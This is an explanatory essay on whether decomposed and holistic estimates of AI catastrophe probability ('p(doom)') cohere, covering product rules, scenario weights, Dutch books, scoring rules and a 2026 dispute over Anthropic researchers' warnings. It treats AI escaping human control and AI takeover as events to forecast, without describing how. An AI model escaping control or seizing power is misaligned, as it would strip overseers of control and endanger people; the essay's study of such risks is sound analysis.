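# Coherence between decomposed and holistic estimates of AI catastrophe probability

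## Two ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe

The probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)", is the likelihood that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. A forecaster can estimate it as a whole, or can split the event into parts, estimate the probability of each part and combine the results. The two methods often give different answers, and forecasters sometimes revise the parts without changing the published total.

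Suppose a forecaster splits the catastrophe into three successive stages: someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly everything by 2050, the AI escapes human control, and the loss of control kills at least a tenth of humanity. She gives the stages probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, and publishes their product, 5%. A year later, after a run of fast progress, she raises the first two to 80% and 50% and leaves the third unchanged. The product is now 10%, but her published figure is still 5%.

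She may have held on to an old number, or she may distrust her own stages because the 5% reflects something she knows that they leave out. We can't tell which from the arithmetic alone, but it does show a discrepancy that needs explaining.

### The arithmetic

All these estimates are subjective probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such a probability as a statement about an assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available to them, and recommends comparing it with a familiar gamble such as a coin flip. An assessor who gives a catastrophe a 5% probability considers it as likely as drawing the only black ball at random from an urn of twenty balls.

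A probability estimate alone doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes he has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. All three get a 50% probability of heads, but new evidence should affect the estimates very differently. Ten heads in a row should leave the estimate for the fair coin unchanged but greatly raise the one for the biased coin.

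A conditional probability is a probability on the assumption that something else has happened, and a chain of stages depends on it. The forecaster's original 40% was her probability that AI escapes human control *if* somebody builds it. Her probability for both together was 50% × 40% = 20%. The product rule carries on down the chain, with each stage taking all the earlier ones as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05

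The best-known estimate of this type, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six stages.

Scenarios are alternatives rather than steps, so their estimates combine as a weighted sum. Each scenario's weight is its probability, and the weights add up to 100%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities and a reader thought rapid progress 30% likely, the total would be 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 60% would raise the total to 6.8% without changing either conditional estimate.

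The probabilities of catastrophe from different causes can be added to get the total, as long as no catastrophe is counted under two causes. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, and other causes for about 2. The philosopher Toby Ord's total of one in six, which includes about 10 percentage points from AI, is also a sum of this kind.

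That condition is easy to break. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, the deaths belong under both AI and pandemics, and a sum that counts them twice will be too high. Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagreed about this overlap. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others saw the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

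A *component estimate* is a probability for one stage, scenario or cause. A *decomposition* is the set of components together with the rule for combining them, and its output is the *recomposed estimate*, which was 5% in the forecaster's first year and 10% in her second. A *direct* or holistic estimate is a probability for the whole event that someone judged without calculating it from components. The *headline estimate* is the single number that gets published, and it can be either recomposed or direct.

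A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules above. The *coherence gap* is the distance between the direct and the recomposed estimate of the same event. If the forecaster's 5% in the second year is her direct judgement, her gap is a factor of two, or five percentage points. Coherence is much weaker than accuracy. Someone who puts three stages at 99% each and the total at 97% is coherent but may be very wrong. *Anchoring*, which psychologists have studied at length in the laboratory, means staying closer to a starting number than the evidence supports. It would explain why the forecaster's 5% didn't move, but so would other things.

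### What "doom" refers to

These comparisons work only if the estimates refer to the same event, and public estimates frequently don't. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Formal studies define their events more carefully, but their definitions differ. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reuses a question from a large survey of AI researchers that covers extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a date. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, sets its threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems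 make the forecasts and the worst outcome listed is the death of a tenth of the world's population.

| Event | Period | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster, a person with a record of very accurate short-run forecasts) |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale | By 2030 | *Prioritizing risks from AI* | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk, on current trends |
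| A tenth of humanity dead because of AI | By 2050 | Harford, on AI forecasters | Under 5% |
| A tenth of humanity dead because of AI | By 2100 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | Kauk, on 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (median) |

The same expert panel gave both the 62% and the 2% estimates. They are consistent because the 62% is for an accident that kills fifty people and the 2% is for one that kills eight hundred million.

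Estimates are harder to compare when catastrophe includes disempowerment than when it is defined by a death toll. AI systems might permanently take power from humanity and leave most people alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats takeover and extinction as separate events and considers views on which a takeover leads to extinction with a probability of 10% or 90%. By the product rule, someone who puts the probability of takeover at 20% would put the probability of extinction at 2% on the first view and 18% on the second. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of takeover and still publish very different risk estimates.

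The probabilities of two different events still constrain each other when one event includes the other. A sudden extinction also kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a coherent forecaster cannot consider extinction more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity over the same period. The probability that an event happens by a given date also cannot fall as that date moves later.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

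On the evening of 8 September 2026, three current or former employees of the AI company Anthropic publicly warned of an AI catastrophe, but their warnings covered two different events and three different periods. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed and put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three posts.

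Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article also reported that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but that to people outside, it sounded like a safety engineer giving one-in-ten odds of a crash.

People changed the event and the period further as they repeated the claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". That is a far stronger claim, because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, cites Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher,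 but Christiano's words were about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". His fuller statement, which Axios quoted, was in effect a two-stage decomposition without numbers. It said that superintelligence built without better alignment would escape human control permanently, and that most people could die if this happened.

Others were stricter about which outcomes to count. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) said at the outset that he meant only extinction, and remarked that 30% within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcome could be similarly bad.

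Hubinger and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagree even after accounting for the difference between the events they forecast. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a tenth of humanity dead by 2050, and the panel's median expert gave that broader event a 5% probability, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's probability of extinction by 2036 is more than twice as high.

It is hard to say why Hubinger's estimate is so much higher, because he didn't break it into component probabilities. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low and did not spell out how later ones might wipe people out. Outsiders therefore can't compare his overall estimate with one recomposed from its parts. If he repeats "more than 10%" next year, they also won't be able to tell whether he has reassessed the risk or is repeating his old estimate.

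Holistic estimates may repeat older figures. Figures near 10% have circulated for years. Scribner lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton added that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". When Kauk asked 241 language models a question from a survey of researchers, the median answer was 10%, and the models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements.

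### Whether the numbers are worth having

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that estimating these probabilities misleads governments. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, theory or personal judgement. Insurers can look up the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no record of anything like losing control of a superintelligent machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. Scientists can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but no such model exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings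 dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a good track record does not justify trusting the judgement, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Proving from their scores that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, so that luck affected them equally, the first total would drop to somewhere around a hundred thousand, which is still more forecasts than any human has on record.

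Narayanan and Kapoor also predict anchoring. Because there is so little evidence to change forecasters' minds, they expect later forecasts to start from published medians, and so to agree more closely without being more accurate. They object to governments restricting AI development on the basis of these subjective forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity.

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Her best point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". She asks how large the increase would be and how small a negligible risk is. Both claims rely on estimates, even though they give no numbers. Hickman also values seeing how a forecast changes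 over time. She cites the Metaculus community's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This example supports her case less, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

One of Hickman's illustrations breaks the rules of probability. She imagines someone who puts AI existential risk at about one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand, a thousandfold update that the text calls tenfold. But a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in a hundred thousand. That is ten times the stated total, before counting any catastrophe that comes without the attack. The person must either raise the total or react less to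 the attack. Readers can catch this error only because the example gives numbers instead of saying "very unlikely" throughout.

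## What probability theory requires of the total when the parts change

The forecaster who raised two of her three stages and went on publishing 5% would have been coherent if the remaining stage had fallen far enough to compensate. Call her stages arrival (of AI that outperforms people), escape (from human control) and deaths. Her total is their product, so doubling or halving any one of them doubles or halves the total. If her old estimates are a, b and c and her new ones are a′, b′ and c′, then

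new total ÷ old total = (a′ ÷ a) × (b′ ÷ b) × (c′ ÷ c)

The total stays the same only if the ratios of each stage's new probability to its old one multiply to exactly 1. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, this is equivalent to the changes in the stages' log probabilities summing to zero.

| Arrival | Escape | Deaths | Product | Changes in natural logarithm since the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
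| 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% | (starting point) |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 5% | +0.47 − 0.47 + 0 = 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | +0.47 + 0.22 + 0 = +0.69 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 5% | +0.47 + 0.22 − 0.69 = 0 |

Because the total is a product, changes in two parts can cancel even when they differ in percentage points. If arrival rises 30 points, from 50% to 80%, and escape falls 15 points, from 40% to 25%, the total stays the same because 1.6 × 0.625 = 1.

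An arrival estimate of 80% can also grow by a factor of 1.25 at most, so if escape and deaths both stay at 25%, the total cannot rise above 6.25%. Someone who is already nearly sure that powerful AI is coming should hardly change her total when she reads about another breakthrough, unless it also changes her estimate of escape or deaths.

When an estimate is split into scenarios, each scenario contributes its probability times the risk within it, and these contributions must add up to the total. With the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's medians, doubling the probability of rapid progress from 30% to 60% raised a reader's total from 4.4% to 6.8%. To stay at 4.4%, she would have to cut the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 6%, since 0.60 × 6% + 0.40 × 2% = 4.4%. Halving that risk to 5% would lower her total to 3.8%, because the slow scenario's contribution also falls, from 1.4% to 0.8%.

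When the total is the sum of risks from separate causes, it stays the same only if the changes in those risks, measured in percentage points, cancel out. The Metaculus figures for extinction or near-extinction were about 3 percentage points from AI and 2 from everything else. A forecaster who decides that pandemics designed with AI belong under AI might move one point to AI, making the figures 4 and 1, and the total would rightly stay at 5%.

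A chain of stages may also cover only some of the routes to the outcome. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write existential risk as the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the probability that it ends in extinction or some other permanent loss. The second is the probability of such a loss without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Multiplying the probabilities in the first term doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because the later probability is conditional on the catastrophe. But leaving out the second term assumes that it is zero. If a forecaster's chain falls from 5% to 3% while her estimate for the gradual route rises from 1% to 3%, her total should stay at 6%, although a reader who sees only the chain would expect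 it to fall.

### When one piece of evidence moves two stages in opposite directions

News of fast progress raises a forecaster's probability for the arrival stage. Its effect on the escape stage depends on what she believes about early systems. If she thinks haste leaves less time for safety work, her probability of escape also rises, and both increases raise the total. If she thinks the first systems to arrive will be easier to correct than later ones, her probability of escape falls.

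A finer breakdown shows how the changes could cancel exactly under the second view. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035, a 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2050, and a 50% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2050. She gives early systems a 20% chance of escaping control and later ones 45%. Her estimate of the chance of escape, if AI arrives by 2050, is the weighted average, (10 × 20% + 40 × 45%) ÷ 50 = 40%. This is close to 45% because she thinks that if AI arrives by 2050, it will probably arrive after 2035.

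She then sees a run of fast progress, which she considers sixteen times as likely if powerful AI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The standard rule for learning from evidence is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that her new probability for anything should equal her old probability for it on the assumption that the evidence is true. She multiplies the 10% by sixteen and rescales all three numbers to add up to 100%, which gives 64% for early arrival, 16% for late arrival and 20% for neither. Arrival is now 80%, and escape is (64 × 20% + 16 × 45%) ÷ 80 = 25%. If her probability for deaths stays at 25%, her total is still 5%.

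Her estimate for escape fell because she now expects a different mix of systems, not because she changed her mind about how dangerous either kind is. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar effect for safety measures. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that humanity would recover from is 8% and the chance of a permanent one is 2%. A safety measure that cuts these to 2% and 1.5% lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3.5%. Existential risk has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but the chance that a catastrophe would be permanent if it happened has more than doubled, from 20% to 43%. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki want people to compare the joint probabilities as well as the conditional ones.

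The forecaster's total didn't change because, before the news, she put the chance of an escape at 20% if AI came early and also at 20% across all the other possibilities, late arrival or none (18 points out of 90). Evidence about which of two equally dangerous situations she is in can't change her estimate of the danger. More generally, conditionalization leaves a total unchanged exactly when the evidence is as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

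But nothing guarantees that equality. If she had given early systems a 30% chance of escaping, the same news would have raised her total from 5.25% to 6.6%. If she had given them a 10% chance, it would have lowered her total from 4.75% to 3.4%. The claim that early systems are easier to correct gives her a reason to move her estimates for the stages in opposite directions, but she needs another reason to think the two changes are the same size.

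The more often the total stays the same when its parts are revised, the more this needs explaining. Suppose each revision multiplies the recomposed total by a factor between one half and two, with all factors equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A 5% total then has about a one in seven chance of still rounding to 5% after one revision, and about a one in three hundred chance of doing so after each of three independent revisions.

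A forecaster can also cause the cancellation herself. In the bottom row of the table, the probability for the deaths stage falls from 25% to 12.5%. She might have halved it because she had read about better defences against engineered pandemics, or because 12.5% kept the total at 5%. Her estimates are coherent either way, but in the second case she is anchored to her old total and has adjusted the stages to fit it.

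### When the numbers only seem to clash

Rounding alone can produce a gap between the published total and the product of the stages. If the forecaster rounds each stage to the nearest five points, then 50%, 40% and 25% could stand for anything from 47.5%, 37.5% and 22.5% up to 52.5%, 42.5% and 27.5%. The products run from 4.0% to 6.1%, so a published total of 4% or 6%, rather than 5%, would not be evidence of incoherence. Rounding can't explain a twofold gap with numbers like these.

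Some components don't affect the total. Suppose the forecaster doubles her probability that a particular company builds powerful AI first, from 30% to 60%. If she thinks its rivals would be equally careful, her total stays the same because the risk doesn't depend on who is first. Similarly, the panel's 62% was for an event that might kill only fifty people. Raising it to 80% need not change the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity, if all the added accidents are small. The probability that such an event becomes a global catastrophe then falls, because the event is more likely but the probability of catastrophe hasn't changed.

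Redefining a stage can change the estimates without any new evidence. Suppose the forecaster loosens her definition of arrival from AI that outperforms people at nearly everything to AI that outperforms them at most office work, and her probability of arrival rises from 50% to 80%. If the systems that meet only the looser definition are too weak to escape, the joint probability of arrival and escape is still 20%, and the probability of escape given arrival becomes 20 ÷ 80 = 25%. These figures match the table's second row, but here the cancellation is not a coincidence, because she has only divided the same event differently.

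Time limits are harder to interpret, because a forecaster can repeat the same number after her view has changed. Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" ran to September 2036 when he wrote it, and would run to September 2037 if he repeated it a year later. With a fixed date, the period covered shrinks as time passes. If a 5% risk by 2050 is spread evenly over the years from 2026, about half of it lies after 2038. Someone who still says 5% in 2038 has roughly doubled her estimate of the yearly risk.

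A group's estimates can be inconsistent even when each member's estimates are coherent. Most panels publish the median answer to each question, and the product of those medians need not equal the median of the members' own products. In this example, three people each multiply the probability that AI arrives by the probability of catastrophe if it does.

| | Arrival, year one | Catastrophe if AI arrives, both years | Own total, year one | Arrival, year two | Own total, year two |
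|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Carla | 80% | 5% | 4% | 80% | 4% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

In year one, the medians multiply to 5%, which is also the median total. In year two, Ana changes her mind about arrival and quadruples her total, while Ben and Carla have no reason to change theirs. The product of the medians rises to 8%, but the median total stays at 5%. Someone who saw only the medians might wrongly think the panel had failed to update its total.

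Averages avoid part of the problem, because a weighted average of coherent sets of event probabilities is itself coherent. The same is not true of conditional probabilities. In year two, the three people's average probability is 70% for arrival and 16.3% for arrival followed by catastrophe, which implies a 23.3% risk of catastrophe if AI arrives. But their conditional estimates average only 21.7%, and multiplying that by 70% gives 15.2% instead of 16.3%. The safe course is to combine each person's answers before summarising the group, which requires the individual responses.

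### What incoherence costs

The classic argument for coherence is about betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and a bookmaker can make one from the forecaster's second-year numbers (stages that multiply to 10%, a headline of 5%). Suppose she will take either side of any bet at odds matching her probabilities. The bookmaker sells her three linked bets, each cancelled unless the stage before it happens. She stakes $10 on arrival, which at 80% returns $12.50. She stakes that $12.50 on escape, which at 50% returns $25, and the $25 on deaths, which at 25% returns $100. In effect, she has paid $10 for a bet that returns $100 if the catastrophe happens. The bookmaker then pays her $5, the price that matches her headline, for her promise to pay $100 if it happens. She loses $5 either way, because if the catastrophe happens she collects $100 and hands it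 over, and if it doesn't, neither side owes anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and states the general theorem that if someone's betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists against odds that obey the rules. Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe from AI at 4%, catastrophe from anything else at 2% and catastrophe from either at 5%. A bookmaker can sell her $100 bets on the two causes for a total of $6 and buy a $100 bet on either from her for $5, leaving her with a certain loss of $1.

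The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because she can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side of each bet would guarantee her a profit. Many philosophers therefore read it as exposing an inconsistency: the forecaster has put two prices, $10 and $5, on the same $100 payout. Ramsey objected that such a person's choices would depend on how someone described the options to her. That matters for policy even if nobody bets. A government that will pay for a safeguard only when the risk exceeds 7% would buy it after reading her estimates for the stages, but not after reading her headline estimate.

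The guaranteed profit also measures how incoherent a set of probabilities is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen language models for the probabilities of various stock returns and computed the largest sure profit per dollar staked. In one answer, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the three numbers earns 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The average profit ran from about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

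That measure suits stock returns better than catastrophes, because it is based on differences in percentage points. The forecaster with 4%, 2% and 5% would lose a third of a cent per dollar. Someone whose causes add up to 1% and whose total is 0.1% would lose slightly less, although her two answers differ by a factor of ten. For small probabilities, the ratio of the two answers is a more informative measure of a coherence gap.

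A second argument appeals to accuracy rather than money. The Brier penalty for a forecast is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.2425 if she reports 65%. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent forecast and any proper rule, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no forecast does this to a coherent one.

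In one example, a broader event includes a narrower one, as a global catastrophe includes extinction. An incoherent forecaster gives 95% to the narrower event and 55% to the broader one, while a coherent forecaster gives them 60% and 90%. The coherent forecaster's penalty is lower in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the broader one does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) connects the two arguments by measuring a Dutch bookmaker's guaranteed profit in points on a proper scoring rule.

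The theorem doesn't identify which of the forecaster's numbers is wrong. Different scoring rules can lead to different repairs, and a repair may change a number that was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of heads but gives 70% to heads and 60% to tails. Under the Brier penalty, the coherent forecasts that beat hers in both outcomes all put heads between about 53% and 57%. The sensible repair is to keep heads at 70% and cut tails to 30%. A forecaster whose stages and headline estimate disagree likewise needs to find out which rests on better evidence, and a direct judgement can sometimes include knowledge that the stages leave out.

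The guaranteed gain from correcting mild incoherence is also tiny. The nearest coherent forecast to 4%, 2% and 5% is about 3.7%, 1.7% and 5.3%, which lowers the Brier penalty by 0.00003 in every outcome. Answering 50% to a single yes-or-no question incurs a penalty of 0.25, more than seven thousand times the size of that reduction.

Psychologists have looked for larger losses in practice and found few. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the literature on several rules of consistency. They found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited in 107 articles on circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preferences that reverse depending on how people are asked, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money, and in most of these four, people soon learned to avoid them. In one experiment, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three rounds of exploitation.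 They also asked about a thousand researchers for counterexamples. The best they received was a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that treated two events together as likelier than one of them alone. An older experiment had found much the same with real payoffs.

Most of that evidence concerns preferences, and the learning took place under conditions that AI forecasters don't have. No one trades against their estimates round after round, and they wouldn't get a second try after an AI catastrophe. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. In a more relevant study they describe, 125 academics, almost all economists, estimated probabilities about prostate cancer screening. The consistency of their answers had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

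Other studies do find a connection between coherence and accuracy. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier research found only weak links, but that giving more weight to coherent people had improved some group forecasts by over 30%. In the paper's own surveys, superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and students on tests of coherence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes "coherentization", in which a statistician adjusts people's probabilities until they satisfy the rules of probability, which can also make them more accurate. Among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings for coherence and accuracy correlated at 0.91. Coherence therefore seems to be a useful sign of careful forecasting across many people or models, but weak evidence about any one of them.

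There may be good reasons to tolerate some incoherence. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited time often have to choose between accuracy and coherence. In one of its examples, a shopper works out carefully which cereal her aunt would prefer, relies on that answer for months, and then thinks it through again. Her new judgement may contradict last week's even though the cereals haven't changed, but she will still be right more often than someone who applies the same crude rule on every visit. Similarly, a forecaster who adjusts her probabilities for the stages as news comes in, but thoroughly reconsiders her total only once a year, will be incoherent for much of the year. That is a reasonable division of effort as long as the yearly review can change the total.

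## Why a direct estimate can hold information that the parts lack

The forecaster whose stages multiply to 10% could say that her published 5% reflects factors the stages omit. Most decompositions do omit some factors, but that explains why the two numbers differ better than it explains why she doesn't change the published one.

### Routes that the stages leave out

The forecaster's stages leave out any catastrophe that begins with a weaker system, or with people using an AI they fully control, as well as the gradual handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki allow for. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that less powerful AI might also pose existential risks in other ways. So if her stage estimates are right, their product is a lower bound on the total probability of catastrophe.

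Experts miss routes even in well-understood fields. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Treating the product as a lower bound can only justify a total above it. A forecaster with a product of 5% could reasonably publish 8%, leaving three percentage points for everything outside the chain. If the product then rose to 7%, she could stay at 8% only by cutting those three points to one, which would require a reason to think the other routes had become less likely. If it rose to 10%, her 8% would be below the bound, and no view about other routes could justify it. The forecaster who publishes 5% is already in that position.

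A direct estimate may also fail to count routes missing from the decomposition. If twenty independent routes each have a 0.2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 3.9%, close to the 4% given by simple addition. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) show in *Is there something special with probabilities?* that addition stays very close to the exact rule while the combined risk is below about 20%. They also review earlier experiments in which people underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, as they would if they averaged the risks, which for these twenty routes would give only 0.2%. Someone with a vague sense that "something else could go wrong" would do better to list the possibilities.

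### When the decomposition may be wrong

The stages might also be badly chosen in a way that makes their product too high. Perhaps the forecaster didn't consider how governments would react between one stage and the next. Ord and colleagues point out that any calculation of a risk gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two terms:

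P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues devised this method for tiny risks. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader sees a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a harsh estimate for a scientific argument. A statistical model they cite suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. One safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps, so a one in ten thousand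 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

When an argument gives a very small probability, doubt about the argument almost always pushes the estimate up. The probabilities claimed for AI catastrophe are larger, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls them "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues expect the possibility of a flawed argument to matter little for moderate risks, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. The change is that small only if the argument is almost certainly sound, and nobody could be that confident in a three-stage model of an unprecedented event. Serious doubt can move a moderate estimate substantially in either direction.

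Suppose the forecaster has 60% trust in her decomposition and would put the risk at 5% if it is wrong. In the first year, the product of her stages is 5%, so her total is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 5% = 5%. In the second, the product is 10% and her total is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 5% = 8%. The total rises by three points while the product rises by five. If her trust and her fallback figure stay the same, the total changes by the change in the product times her trust in it. With 20% trust it would rise to 6%, and with less than 10% it would still round to 5%. It stays at exactly 5% only if she gives the decomposition no weight, which would mean that she never based her total on the stages.

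She might answer that she trusts the stages less now that they give 10%. With a fallback of 5%, this can't keep her total at 5%, because any mixture of 10% and 5% is above 5%. With a fallback of 2%, her first-year total would be 3.8%, and it would stay there if her trust fell from 60% to 22.5%. That fall might be reasonable if the news had undermined the model, for instance by showing that AI can outperform people at nearly everything without the abilities that her escape stage assumes. She is anchoring if her only objection to the 10% is that it is higher than her old number.

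The fallback also needs justification, and Ord and colleagues consider this term, the risk given a flawed argument, the hardest in the formula to estimate. It may also need to change as news arrives, since fast AI progress would raise the risk under many rival ways of dividing the problem. If her fallback rose from 5% to 7%, her total would be 8.8%.

A forecaster who distrusts one decomposition can build another. If two decompositions each have a 40% chance of being wrong, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 16%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments so that the later ones matter only if the earlier ones fail. A forecaster who has divided the catastrophe into stages could also divide it into scenarios and see whether she gets 10% again. Her two models would share many of her beliefs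 about AI, so the chance that both are wrong would be higher than 16%.

### How errors in the stages combine

Even a sound decomposition gives an unreliable total if its inputs are unreliable. Suppose each stage estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so that a stated 40% might stand for 27% or 60%. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the product is the sum of the errors in the stages. If those errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical logarithmic error grows with the square root of the number of stages. A three-stage product is then typically wrong by a factor of 2.0, and a six-stage product by a factor of 2.7. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the forecaster is pessimistic about everything, none of them cancel and a three-stage product is wrong by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

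A direct estimate that is typically within a factor of two of the truth would therefore be at least as good as a three-stage product with independent errors. This supports judging the whole event directly, but noise in the product is no reason to think the truth lies below it rather than above it.

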